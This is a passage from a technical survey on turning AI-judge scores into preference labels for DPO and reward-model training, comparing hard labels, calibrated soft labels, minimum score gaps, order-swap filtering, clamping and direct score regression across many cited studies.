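Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the same scores for DPO but dropped the margin. They labeled the response with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They didn't always reject the lowest-scoring response because random selection gave more varied pairs and a harder task. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, while Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 6.86.

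More recent pipelines often use the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them from 1 to 10 and pairing the highest with the lowest. A pair is kept only if the top score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. Responses to safety prompts are scored from 1 to 5 under a looser rule, which requires a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. This process produced about 150,000 pairs for each of two models.

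Pairing the best response with the worst can make the label temperature almost irrelevant. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does this with responses from a pool of models of very unequal ability, and the mean gap over its 245,898 pairs is 3.77 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 4. At *T* = 1, a gap of that size gives the higher-scoring response a 0.98 probability of being labeled as preferred, so sampled labels would mostly match hard ones.

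### Minimum gaps

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) explains where one such threshold comes from. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, whose theory calls for soft labels equal to the logistic function of the difference between two win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so these labels can't exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. The practical version multiplies the win rates by a constant, which is equivalent to lowering *T*, and keeps only pairs with a wide gap in judge score. The soft labels should then be close enough to 1 to replace with hard labels. Tsai and colleagues point out that a wide gap on a judge's 0–6 scale is not necessarily a wide gap in win rate, and that they haven't measured how good the approximation is.

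They did vary the minimum gap, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are against GPT-4o and adjusted for length. The model's win rate before training was 31.7%.

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 removed almost 99% of the pairs without a visible drop in performance. Each row is a single run from 2024, and differences of a point or two are well within the noise. The model may learn more from each pair with a wide gap, or it may have needed very few pairs of any kind. A run on 1,815 randomly chosen pairs would help separate the two explanations, but the sweep doesn't include one.

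A minimum gap is a crude way of using the size of the gap. When DPO training starts from its reference model, the policy's margin is zero for every pair, so, as Tsai and colleagues note, all hard-labelled pairs pull on the policy with the same initial weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to a margin *z* inside the logistic function is σ(*z*) − *q*, where *q* is the label. At *z* = 0, a hard label pulls with strength 0.5 and a soft label with *q* − 0.5. Relative to a hard label, the initial pulls are:

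| Gap | Hard label | Hard label, minimum gap 2 | Soft label, slope 1 | Soft label, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.72 |

With the threshold, a pair scored 8 and 7 has no influence, while a pair scored 8 and 6 has as much influence as one scored 8 and 2. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice depends on the judge's units just as *T* does. In their main runs, Tsai and colleagues required a gap of two points in general but only one when the model in training beat GPT-4o's own response, because GPT-4o tends to overrate its own writing. *TUR-DPO* (2026) has no such threshold and keeps ties and uncertain pairs with smaller weights.

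### Agreement across both orders

Other pipelines ask the judge to compare two responses without scoring them. The verdict can then depend on which response comes first. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, reports that swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, one judge reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5% when asked again in the same order, so most of the reversals were due to position rather than random variation.

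The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and keep the pair only if the same response wins twice. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes this as filtering the instability rather than resolving it, since it drops the unstable pairs and shrinks the dataset. The filter probably removes many of the same pairs that a minimum score gap would. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that many questions whose two answers scored nearly the same also had unstable verdicts when the judge had to pick a winner.

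A verdict can survive the swap and still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the shorter response, for instance, passes perfectly.

Something close to this happened in a small experiment by Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*. Qian wanted a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write Chinese essays with fewer stock phrases and repetition loops. The judge compared 382 pairs of the model's own essays in both orders and gave a consistent verdict on 307. Qian set aside 240 of these for training and held out the other 67, which came from eight other prompts. The first DPO run used only 89 training pairs. On the held-out prompts, its essays beat the starting model's in 18 comparisons, lost in 2 and tied in 4, a win rate of 0.833 with ties counted as half (95% interval 0.708 to 0.938).

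Training on all 240 pairs shrank the median essay to 75 characters, though the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs, and DPO trained the model to write short ones. Qian fixed this by adding a term to the loss that raises the probability of the chosen essays, and the win rate was then 0.771. In a direct comparison, this model did no better than the one trained on 89 pairs.

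The 0.833 win rate shows that a small model can learn a judge's preferences from a few dozen filtered hard labels. It can't be credited to hard labelling in particular, because no run used soft labels or restored the 75 inconsistent pairs. The judge also named only winners, so there was no score gap to turn into a soft label. The same judge model supplied the training labels and the final verdicts, so a bias toward short essays would also raise the win rate. Median essay length fell from 237 characters before training to 151 after the first run. Qian has released the 382 pairs with soft labels, so the missing comparison would be easy to run.

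### Narrow wins and confident mistakes

Without a threshold, a win by 9 to 8 counts the same as a win by 8 to 2. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that DPO can then greatly raise the probability of a response that is only marginally better, or even slightly worse. It suggests this may be why DPO did worse than plain supervised training on SHP, a dataset built from human votes. It also says that small gaps in GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores reflect real differences in quality, so the objection is weaker for a good AI judge than for a vote count.

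There is some direct evidence that hard labels discard real information. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two people made the same 300 comparisons as an AI judge. They agreed with each other 55% of the time on the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% where it was most confident. Hard labels treat both sets of comparisons alike. Both people were study authors, though they never saw the judge's output.

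Hard labels also turn the judge's errors into certain targets. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators on 59.7% of 400 comparisons, with ties allowed, and with the majority of three annotators on 68.6%. The annotators agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with GPT-4. Many of these disagreements are probably matters of taste, but a hard label treats every verdict as certain, so when the judge is wrong, the loss keeps falling as the model widens its margin in favor of the worse response. Softening the labels helps only to the extent that score gaps are smaller when the judge is wrong than when it is right. A six-point gap in favor of the wrong response does nearly as much damage at *T* = 1 as at *T* = 0.

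### Recovering strengths by averaging

Defenders of hard labels can reply that a single label doesn't need to show how strongly the judge prefers a response, because many labels together do. If a judge prefers one response in 65 of 100 repeated comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 100 hard labels puts the two responses 0.62 apart, the log-odds of 65%. *From Weights to Words* (2026) relies on this. It collects about 30 pairwise verdicts per option, asks for each in both orders, discards the inconsistent ones, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses to give every option a graded score.

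Averaging repeated verdicts works only if the verdicts vary. A judge that returns 8 and 6 on every run produces 100 identical labels, and their average is 1, the same as for a pair scored 10 and 0. Some researchers create the variation themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), the judge compared each pair 50 times at a decoding temperature of 1.2, chosen to imitate the spread of human opinion. The resulting proportions depend on that temperature, so someone must again choose the pipeline's noise setting. An order filter works against the averaging because it discards pairs on which the verdicts differ.

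Preference datasets rarely repeat a pair, but a reward model can average over similar ones. If responses with a worked example win 70% of their comparisons, the model can learn a moderate value for worked examples even though every label is hard. This teaches it how often a feature wins, but not by how much. For example, adding a worked example might always gain one point from the judge, while adding citations gains five points in 80% of cases and loses one point in the rest. The average gain is 1 point for worked examples and 3.8 for citations, yet hard labels would make worked examples look better.

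## The view that labels should match how often people agree

A designer can choose *T* so that the labels match how often people agree with the judge, rather than treating every verdict as certain. This requires collecting human votes on pairs the judge has scored and counting how often people prefer the higher-scored response at each score gap. With *T* set this way, a label of 0.7 means that people choose the higher-scored response 70% of the time. Statisticians call such probabilities calibrated.

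Training on a soft label pulls the reward gap towards the log-odds of that label, so a reward model trained on calibrated labels should learn gaps that predict human choices. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the expected loss is exactly the same as with real human votes if the labels for each pair average out to the share of people who prefer the first response.

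Hard labels fail that condition whenever people are split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with scoring rules. On a pair that divides people 70 to 30, a judge that reports 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 against a random person's vote, compared with 0.30 for a judge that reports 1.

### Fitting the slope to votes

Each pair in the fit needs a score gap *s* and a human vote *y*, which is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. The slope is *k*.

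1. Pick a trial value of *k*. It gives each pair a probability σ(*ks*) that a person chooses the first response.
2. Note the probability this gave to the vote that was actually cast: σ(*ks*) if *y* is 1, and 1 − σ(*ks*) if *y* is 0.
3. Add up the logarithms of those probabilities over all the pairs:

$$\ell(k) = \sum \big[\,y\log\sigma(ks) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(ks))\,\big]$$

4. Find the *k* with the highest total. *T* is 1/*k*.

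This is maximum likelihood, or logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept. The total has a single peak, where its derivative is zero:

$$\sum s\,\big(y - \sigma(ks)\big) = 0$$

Suppose that people sided with the higher score in 60 of 100 pairs with a gap of one point, and in 75 of 100 pairs with a gap of four. With the higher-scored response listed first in every pair, the equation becomes

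$$\big(60 - 100\,\sigma(k)\big) + 4\,\big(75 - 100\,\sigma(4k)\big) = 0$$

and its solution is *k* = 0.285, so *T* is about 3.5 points. The labels come out at 0.57 and 0.76, against true rates of 0.60 and 0.75. One slope cannot match both rates, because the one-point pairs alone would need a slope of 0.41 and the four-point pairs 0.27. The fit lands nearer the second because each pair's error counts in proportion to its gap.

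If people always sided with the higher score, the total would keep rising with *k* and the fit would approach hard labels, which would be calibrated in that case. If people sided with the higher score half the time at every gap, *k* would be zero and every label would be 0.5.

### A test on 55 language models

Kargi and Salinas ran this fit for eight open-weight judges, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Each judge scored about 25,000 of these "battles" among 55 models. It saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The gap is the average difference between the two answers' scores. The fit left out ties, which make up about 40% of the human votes.

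When the judge and the person both picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% of the time at gaps above four points, so the judge's verdict is more reliable when the gap is wide. The fitted slopes correspond to values of *T* between 1.7 and 2.8 points.

With a slope of 1, labels from the judge Qwen3-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.14, meaning that the predicted and observed rates of agreement differed by 14 percentage points on average. The fitted slope of 0.50 reduced this error to 0.03. After fitting, the average error across all eight judges was 0.05. Qwen3-32B was the best calibrated, while the worst, Qwen3.5-27B, was still about ten percentage points overconfident.

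Kargi and Salinas then used the labels to rate the models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judged battles and compared the ratings with those from human votes, on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. When they rated a model, they fitted the slope without any votes on its battles. The errors are in Elo points:

| Judge | Slope | *T* | Error, hard labels | Error, soft labels |
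|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.54 | 1.9 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.38 | 2.6 | 48.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 1.7 | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 1.7 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 2.4 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 2.2 | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 16.7 |

Switching from hard to soft labels reduced the mean error from 45.9 points to 17.9. The order of the models barely changed, and no judge's rank correlation with the human leaderboard moved by more than 0.012. Hard labels ranked the models roughly correctly but exaggerated the gaps between them. For example, if people prefer one model to another in 64% of battles but a judge scores it higher in 75%, the gap is 191 points with hard labels and 100 with human votes. On average, hard labels rated the weakest quarter of the models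 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Soft labels slightly overcorrected, rating the weakest quarter 12 points too high and the strongest quarter 24 points too low.

This is good evidence that uncalibrated labels distort a leaderboard. It is much weaker evidence about reward training, because Kargi and Salinas trained no reward model and no policy. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard depends only on the sum of each model's labels, so errors on individual pairs can cancel, but they may not cancel when a reward model has to learn from the text of individual responses.

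In one of their own checks, they replaced every decisive label with a constant 0.75 for the winner, whatever the gap. The mean error was 17.5 points, against 17.8 for the fitted slopes in the same comparison. They picked 0.75 in hindsight because it did best, so the comparison was not quite fair. Still, 0.75 is close to how often these judges and people agree when both pick a winner (72% to 78%), which makes it calibrated on average. It is also equivalent to a constant flip rate of 25%. The leaderboard results therefore support getting the average label right, but don't show whether labels should be more confident when the gap is larger.

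The share of AI judges who favor an answer is a poor substitute for the share of people who do. When Kargi and Salinas used the share of the eight judges favoring each answer as the label, the error was 43.7 points, hardly better than the 47.6 of an average single judge with hard labels. Averaging the eight judges' calibrated probabilities reduced the error to 15.9 points.

### What the fit does about units

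Fitting also solves the problem of invented units, since a judge with a longer scale gets a proportionally larger *T*. Kargi and Salinas had three of the judges score a sample of 5,000 battles again on different scales. Converting their slopes gives:

| Judge's scale | Fitted slope | *T*, in points | *T* as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1, six criteria | 4.42–4.89 | 0.20–0.23 | 20–23% |
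| 0–5, six criteria | 0.79–1.05 | 0.96–1.27 | 19–25% |
| 1–10, six criteria | 0.42–0.52 | 1.9–2.4 | 21–27% |
| 0–100, six criteria | 0.037–0.051 | 20–27 | 20–27% |
| 0–10, one overall score | 0.28–0.43 | 2.3–3.5 | 23–35% |

These judges' scores did roughly stretch to fit the scale, which was not guaranteed. Leaving *T* at 1 would be about right for the 0–5 scale, but too low by a factor of 20 or more for the 0–100 scale. The last row also suggests that JudgeArena's unexplained slope of 0.3 is reasonable for its format, a single score from 0 to 10.

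### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers had encountered overconfident labels in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using labels from an AI judge instead of humans. The judge read a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, then answered "(A)" or "(B)" to say which response was better by that principle. Its probabilities for the two answers, rescaled to add up to 1, became the soft labels for 182,831 comparisons.

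Bai and colleagues reported that soft labels "led to much better results than hard labels", but gave no figures for the comparison. They suspected soft labels did better because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they were on a set of test questions. The correct answers in that test came from the researchers' own ranking of the responses, not from a population's votes.

When Bai and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step before answering, large models became more accurate on the test questions. But the written reasoning usually stated which option was better, so the answer that followed had a probability close to 0 or 1, and the labels were in effect hard again. Recovering soft labels would have required sampling several chains of reasoning for every pair, so they clamped the probabilities instead. Limiting them to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and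 40–60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

Clamping the labels limits the reward gap that minimizes the loss. For a label of 0.999, that gap is 6.9. Clamping the label to 0.8 reduces the gap to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and clamping it to 0.6 reduces the gap to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, about a seventeenth of the original.

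A high temperature also shrinks the gaps, but in a different pattern. The table compares clamping at 40–60% with a constant flip rate of 0.4 and with a temperature of 11.3, chosen so that a label of 0.99 becomes 0.60:

| Original label | Clamped to 40–60% | Flip rate of 0.4 | Temperature of 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
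| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Step-by-step reasoning produced near-certain labels, and clamping such labels has the same effect as reversing 40% of them at random. The temperature still separates 0.99 from 0.9999, but clamping removes that difference. With this judge the loss probably mattered little, since the last few decimals reflected how definite the reasoning's conclusion was.

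Clamping probably did not work by calibrating the labels. A winner's label of 0.6 is calibrated only if the judge is right 60% of the time, and the results on the test questions suggest it was right more often. A simpler explanation is that clamping made the reward gaps smaller. Bai and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning settings for every run, so smaller gaps may have put less optimization pressure on the policy.

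### Soft labels as targets and as weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) took its soft labels from a judge's answer probabilities, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had done, and asked what DPO should do with them. The usual method, called conservative DPO, makes the soft label *q* the target of the loss. The new method, geometric DPO, makes it a weight. It replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, which works out to multiplying the margin by 2*q* − 1:

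$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2q-1)\,[\,m(\text{chosen}) - m(\text{rejected})\,]\big)$$

The multiplier is 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.1 for a label of 0.55 and zero for a tie.

At the start of training, both methods give gradients of the same size if β is the same. Under conservative DPO, the gradient shrinks to zero as the policy's own preference probability reaches *q*, and it reverses if the probability goes past *q*. But under geometric DPO, the margin keeps growing as it does with hard labels, only more slowly for uncertain pairs.

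The experiments trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. Most labels in the standard datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs with closer contests. The table gives the share of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one of its own:

| Dataset | Before | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
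| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Conservative DPO, which uses the soft label as a target, did worse than training on hard labels on three of the four datasets. Against plans written by GPT-4, its win rate was 35.7%, compared with 66.2% for hard labels and 72.4% for geometric DPO. Conservative DPO produced worse text even though it was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the judge would prefer.

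*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. A policy that exactly fits moderate preferences moves only a moderate distance from its reference model. If the reference model's most likely response is poor, it may still be the most likely response after training, and users would then get it at a decoding temperature of 0. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and training data that peaked at a low-reward action, the most likely action under conservative DPO stayed in the low-reward region, while the other two methods moved towards high reward.

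This is the most direct evidence against using probabilities as targets, though it has gaps. Nobody had calibrated the labels to human judgments, and PaLM 2-L supplied both the labels and the final verdicts. Some of conservative DPO's deficit may also come from setting the DPO coefficient, β, too high. A label of 0.7 sets the target for β times the margin at 0.85, so halving β doubles the target margin. With IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, soft targets did slightly better than hard labels on harmless dialogue (81.9% against 80.4%), and weighting did better than both (87.2%).

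### Grades with a number attached

Soft labels can also come from asking annotators how much better a response is. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose keeping every grade and defining it numerically in the instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response, and the training label would be 0.75.

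No annotator knows what the population thinks, but the scheme only needs their guesses to be right on average. Francis Galton reported an example of this in 1907, when 787 guesses of an ox's weight in a contest averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. It is an open question whether guesses about other people's preferences are also accurate on average. The experiment does not address it, because its labels came from a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

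In that experiment, each pair's probability was computed from its score gap divided by a temperature. Liu and colleagues trained small reward models on the exact probabilities, on versions rounded at random to five or three levels, and on sampled labels of 0 or 1. On RewardBench, a benchmark unlike the training data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better response 81.9% of the time with exact probabilities, 81.0% with five levels, 80.2% with three, and 76.7% with 0-or-1 labels. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 87.0% with exact probabilities to 82.4% with 0-or-1 labels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point.

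Adding a middle level for near-ties gave most of the benefit. All four kinds of label have the same expected value, so the gain comes from removing the variance that sampling adds. Liu and colleagues didn't include hard labels, which don't have that variance, so the result favors soft labels only over sampled ones.

### Training the judge to predict the split

A fitted temperature *T* can only rescale the gaps between the judge's scores. If the judge gives the same gap to a pair that divides people evenly and a pair that doesn't, no temperature will give them different label probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore trained the judge itself to state the percentage of people who would prefer a response.

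One of their methods needs only a single vote per pair. The judge writes a probability *p*, and reinforcement learning rewards it with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is the vote. If a share *p*\* of people vote 1, the expected reward is

$$1 - p^*(1-p)^2 - (1-p^*)\,p^2$$

which is highest at *p* = *p*\*. The judge earns the most by reporting the true split, although it never sees one.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by one fitted number. They measured the squared error of each prediction against the split among ten votes, and how often the judge sided with the majority:

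| Judge | Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Raw probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fitted temperature | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained judge | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Raw probabilities | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fitted temperature | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained judge | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |

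For Gemma, fitting a single temperature achieved four-fifths of the reduction in squared error that came from training on 50,000 votes, and it gave slightly better calibration. Training's added benefit came mainly from changing which response the judge preferred, which no positive temperature can do. After training, the judge was also less sensitive to the order of the responses.

The "people" here were Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested the trained Gemma judge on real human annotations, where it matched the majority of three people 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. A majority vote is a hard label, so that test doesn't show whether the judge's stated percentages match how people split.

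Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added a calibration term to the training of a judge for Indian languages. The judge loses reward in proportion to how far its scores fall from Gemini Flash's labels on a seven-point scale. In 78% of cases, all of the judge's sampled verdicts picked the same side, but the calibration term still gave it something to learn from. Calibration kept improving after accuracy had stopped improving. However, the judge was calibrated to another AI model, and Raj and colleagues haven't checked it against human preferences in those languages.

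### What a 70% rate can mean

The phrase "how often people agree" is ambiguous. Each Chatbot Arena battle has one human vote, so a rate of 70% at some gap means that the vote matched the judge's preference on 70% of the *pairs*. Each pair at that gap might divide people 70 to 30, or everyone might agree with the judge on seven pairs in ten and disagree on the other three. The fitted slope is the same in both cases. In the second case, the correct labels are 1 and 0, and 0.7 is just the best guess for someone who knows only the gap. Liu and colleagues' condition would then fail, because it has to hold for each pair separately.

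Even a true split among people can have several causes. Take three pairs on which 70% of votes favor the same response:

- One response contains a plain error. Of the voters, 40% notice it and 60% guess, so the better response gets 40% plus half of 60%.
- The prompt asks about Python. Most voters want the programming language, and 30% want the snake.
- The prompt asks for criticism of a poem. Most voters prefer bluntness, and 30% prefer tact.

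A calibrated label is 0.7 for all three cases. For the factual error, this is too low because the guesses carry no information about the responses, and anyone who knew the share of guessers could correct the rate to (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1. In the Python case, the right answer depends on the person asking. Only the poem involves a real difference in values, and there 0.7 accurately describes the population. Li and colleagues see such differences as the main reason to keep the percentages, because a majority label erases the minority's view. A soft label records that view, but the reward model still ranks the blunt response first for everyone.

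The Kargi and Salinas data may include some careless votes or confident mistakes by the judges. At gaps above four points, a slope of 0.5 predicts agreement of at least 88%, but the average over the eight judges was 85%. A fixed share of random votes would lower the top of the curve like this. A single slope can't represent such a ceiling, so the fitted value is a compromise between wide gaps and narrow ones.

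Labels also depend on how ties are treated. Kargi and Salinas dropped ties because a tie has no direction to fit. When they counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the slopes fell by nearly half and the mean Elo error rose by about 7 points. A slope of 0.5 would become about 0.28, which would lower the label for a two-point gap from 0.73, the human agreement rate among people who expressed a preference, to 0.64, the rate among everyone.

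Some designers don't want labels to follow popular opinion at all. *Constitutional AI* includes a principle based on what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. If voters reward flattery but the judge is instructed not to, fitting *T* to the votes means counting the judge's correct verdicts as mistakes, which raises *T* for every pair, including those that don't involve flattery.

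### New prompts and new people

A slope fitted on one set of votes may be wrong for another. Kargi and Salinas repeated their fit on two more sets. On a later set from Chatbot Arena, with newer models, the slopes were similar to before, ranging from 0.40 to 0.60. On votes from ComparIA, a French-language site run by the French government, the slopes were lower for every judge. GPT-OSS-120B's slope fell from 0.58 to 0.37, so its label for a two-point gap should be 0.68 on the French battles rather than 0.76.

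For five of the judges, reusing the original slopes on ComparIA barely changed the leaderboard's mean error, which was 32.3 Elo points, compared with 32.0 after refitting. This also confirms that a leaderboard provides little information about individual labels.

The two Qwen judges did much worse. Their slopes fell to 0.13 and 0.14, because on the French battles a wide gap was barely more reliable than a narrow one. Qwen3-32B, the best-calibrated judge on the original data, became the worst, and refitting didn't fix it. The rank correlation between its leaderboard and the human one was 0.58 with refitted soft labels, compared with 0.81 with hard labels. It also changed its winner in 46.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped, a warning sign that can be detected without human votes. Kargi and Salinas recommend replacing a judge that fails such a check.

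Training pairs differ even more from all of these collections. Arena battles compare different models, whereas preference pipelines often compare two samples from the same model, which tend to be closer in quality and to differ in other ways. A slope from arena votes may therefore not apply to training pairs. Collecting votes on the pipeline's own pairs would avoid this problem, and the number needed is modest. In the main experiment, the slopes came within 0.05 of their final values after about 50 battles per model, or roughly 2,750 in all.

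## The view that scores should be used without making pairs

A judge that scores two responses 8 and 6 has already supplied the kind of number that reinforcement learning needs. The usual pipeline turns the scores into labels and then trains a reward model to turn the labels back into numbers. At best this recovers the original scores divided by *T*, and with hard labels it loses the size of the gaps between scores. On this view, a pipeline should train on the scores directly, and the designer would then not have to choose *T*.

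### Trade-offs that wins can't settle

Ordinal data record which response won, and cardinal data also record by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best policy from ordinal data.

Suppose policies A and B differ on only two prompts. A gives the better answer about a drug dose, and B writes the better birthday message. Two developers value these differences as follows:

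| | Drug dose | Birthday message | Better policy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | A better by 5 | B better by 1 | A, by 4 |
| Second developer | A better by 1 | B better by 5 | B, by 4 |

Both developers would label A's dose and B's message as the winners, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm that uses only the dataset must return the same policy to both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would label those the same way too.

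The proof assumes that A and B are the only policies available. If training could produce a policy with A's dose and B's message, both developers would prefer it, and ordinal labels would be enough to find it. The argument therefore matters only if training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. Some of those increases may be ordinary training noise.

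The same problem can arise on a single prompt if outcomes are random. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compares an option that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of comparisons, but it earns −1.1 on average.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study the opposite case, a cautious strategy that loses most comparisons narrowly and occasionally wins by a lot. Their example is backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its reasoning, which wastes time on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. When they showed Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, it usually preferred the answer without backtracking. They prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the number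 of strategies it can choose from. A small number of cardinal scores is enough to keep that factor constant.

These proofs are arguments against hard labels but not against soft ones, because the log-odds of soft labels preserve the relative size of the gaps between scores. Zhao and colleagues accept that label noise can reveal how strong a preference is if the noise follows a known rule, but they doubt that anyone knows the rule for human labelers. The designer of a synthetic pipeline knows the rule because they chose *T*.

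### How to train on scores

The simplest method is score regression, which trains a reward model to predict the judge's score *s* for each response:

$$\text{loss} = \big(r - s\big)^2$$

Difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the gap in reward to the gap in score:

$$\text{loss} = \big(\,[r_1 - r_2] - [s_1 - s_2]\,\big)^2$$

This method still uses responses two at a time, but without labeling either one as better. If the judge gives every response to a prompt an extra point, the point cancels. Whitfill and Slocum show that such an offset is harmless, because adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Stretching the rewards on only one prompt can change it. They also give a version without a reward model, in which DPO's β·*m* replaces *r*.

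With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, difference regression and soft labels lead to the same rewards, up to the factor *T*. They differ in which errors they correct first. Suppose a reward model has learned half of each gap, so its margin is 1 where the scores differ by 2, and 4 where they differ by 8. With soft labels at *T* = 1, the gradient on the margin is about eight times as large for the pair with the narrower gap, because the probabilities for margins of 4 and 8 are both close to 1. With squared error, it is four times as large for the pair with the wider gap. This extra weight on wide gaps helps if they mark the improvements that matter most, but hurts if some of them are judge errors.

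A pipeline can also use the judge's score directly as the reward, without a reward model, as direct RLAIF does. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, that score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. Reward models can become stale as the policy starts to write responses unlike those they were trained on, and using the judge directly avoids this. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also takes numerical rewards straight from an AI judge.

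According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, direct RLAIF did better than training through a reward model fitted to AI preferences. That comparison can't isolate the effect of making pairs, because direct RLAIF also replaces the reward model, which may have become stale, with the original judge.

### Payments instead of wins

Whitfill and Slocum tested difference regression with amounts of money. They asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labelers said naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better response.

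In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. Difference regression favored the labeler's choice in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, but in those, using the amounts usually improved the decision. Difference regression was right in 91.7% of them and DPO in 33.3% (both could count as right if the labeler was indifferent).

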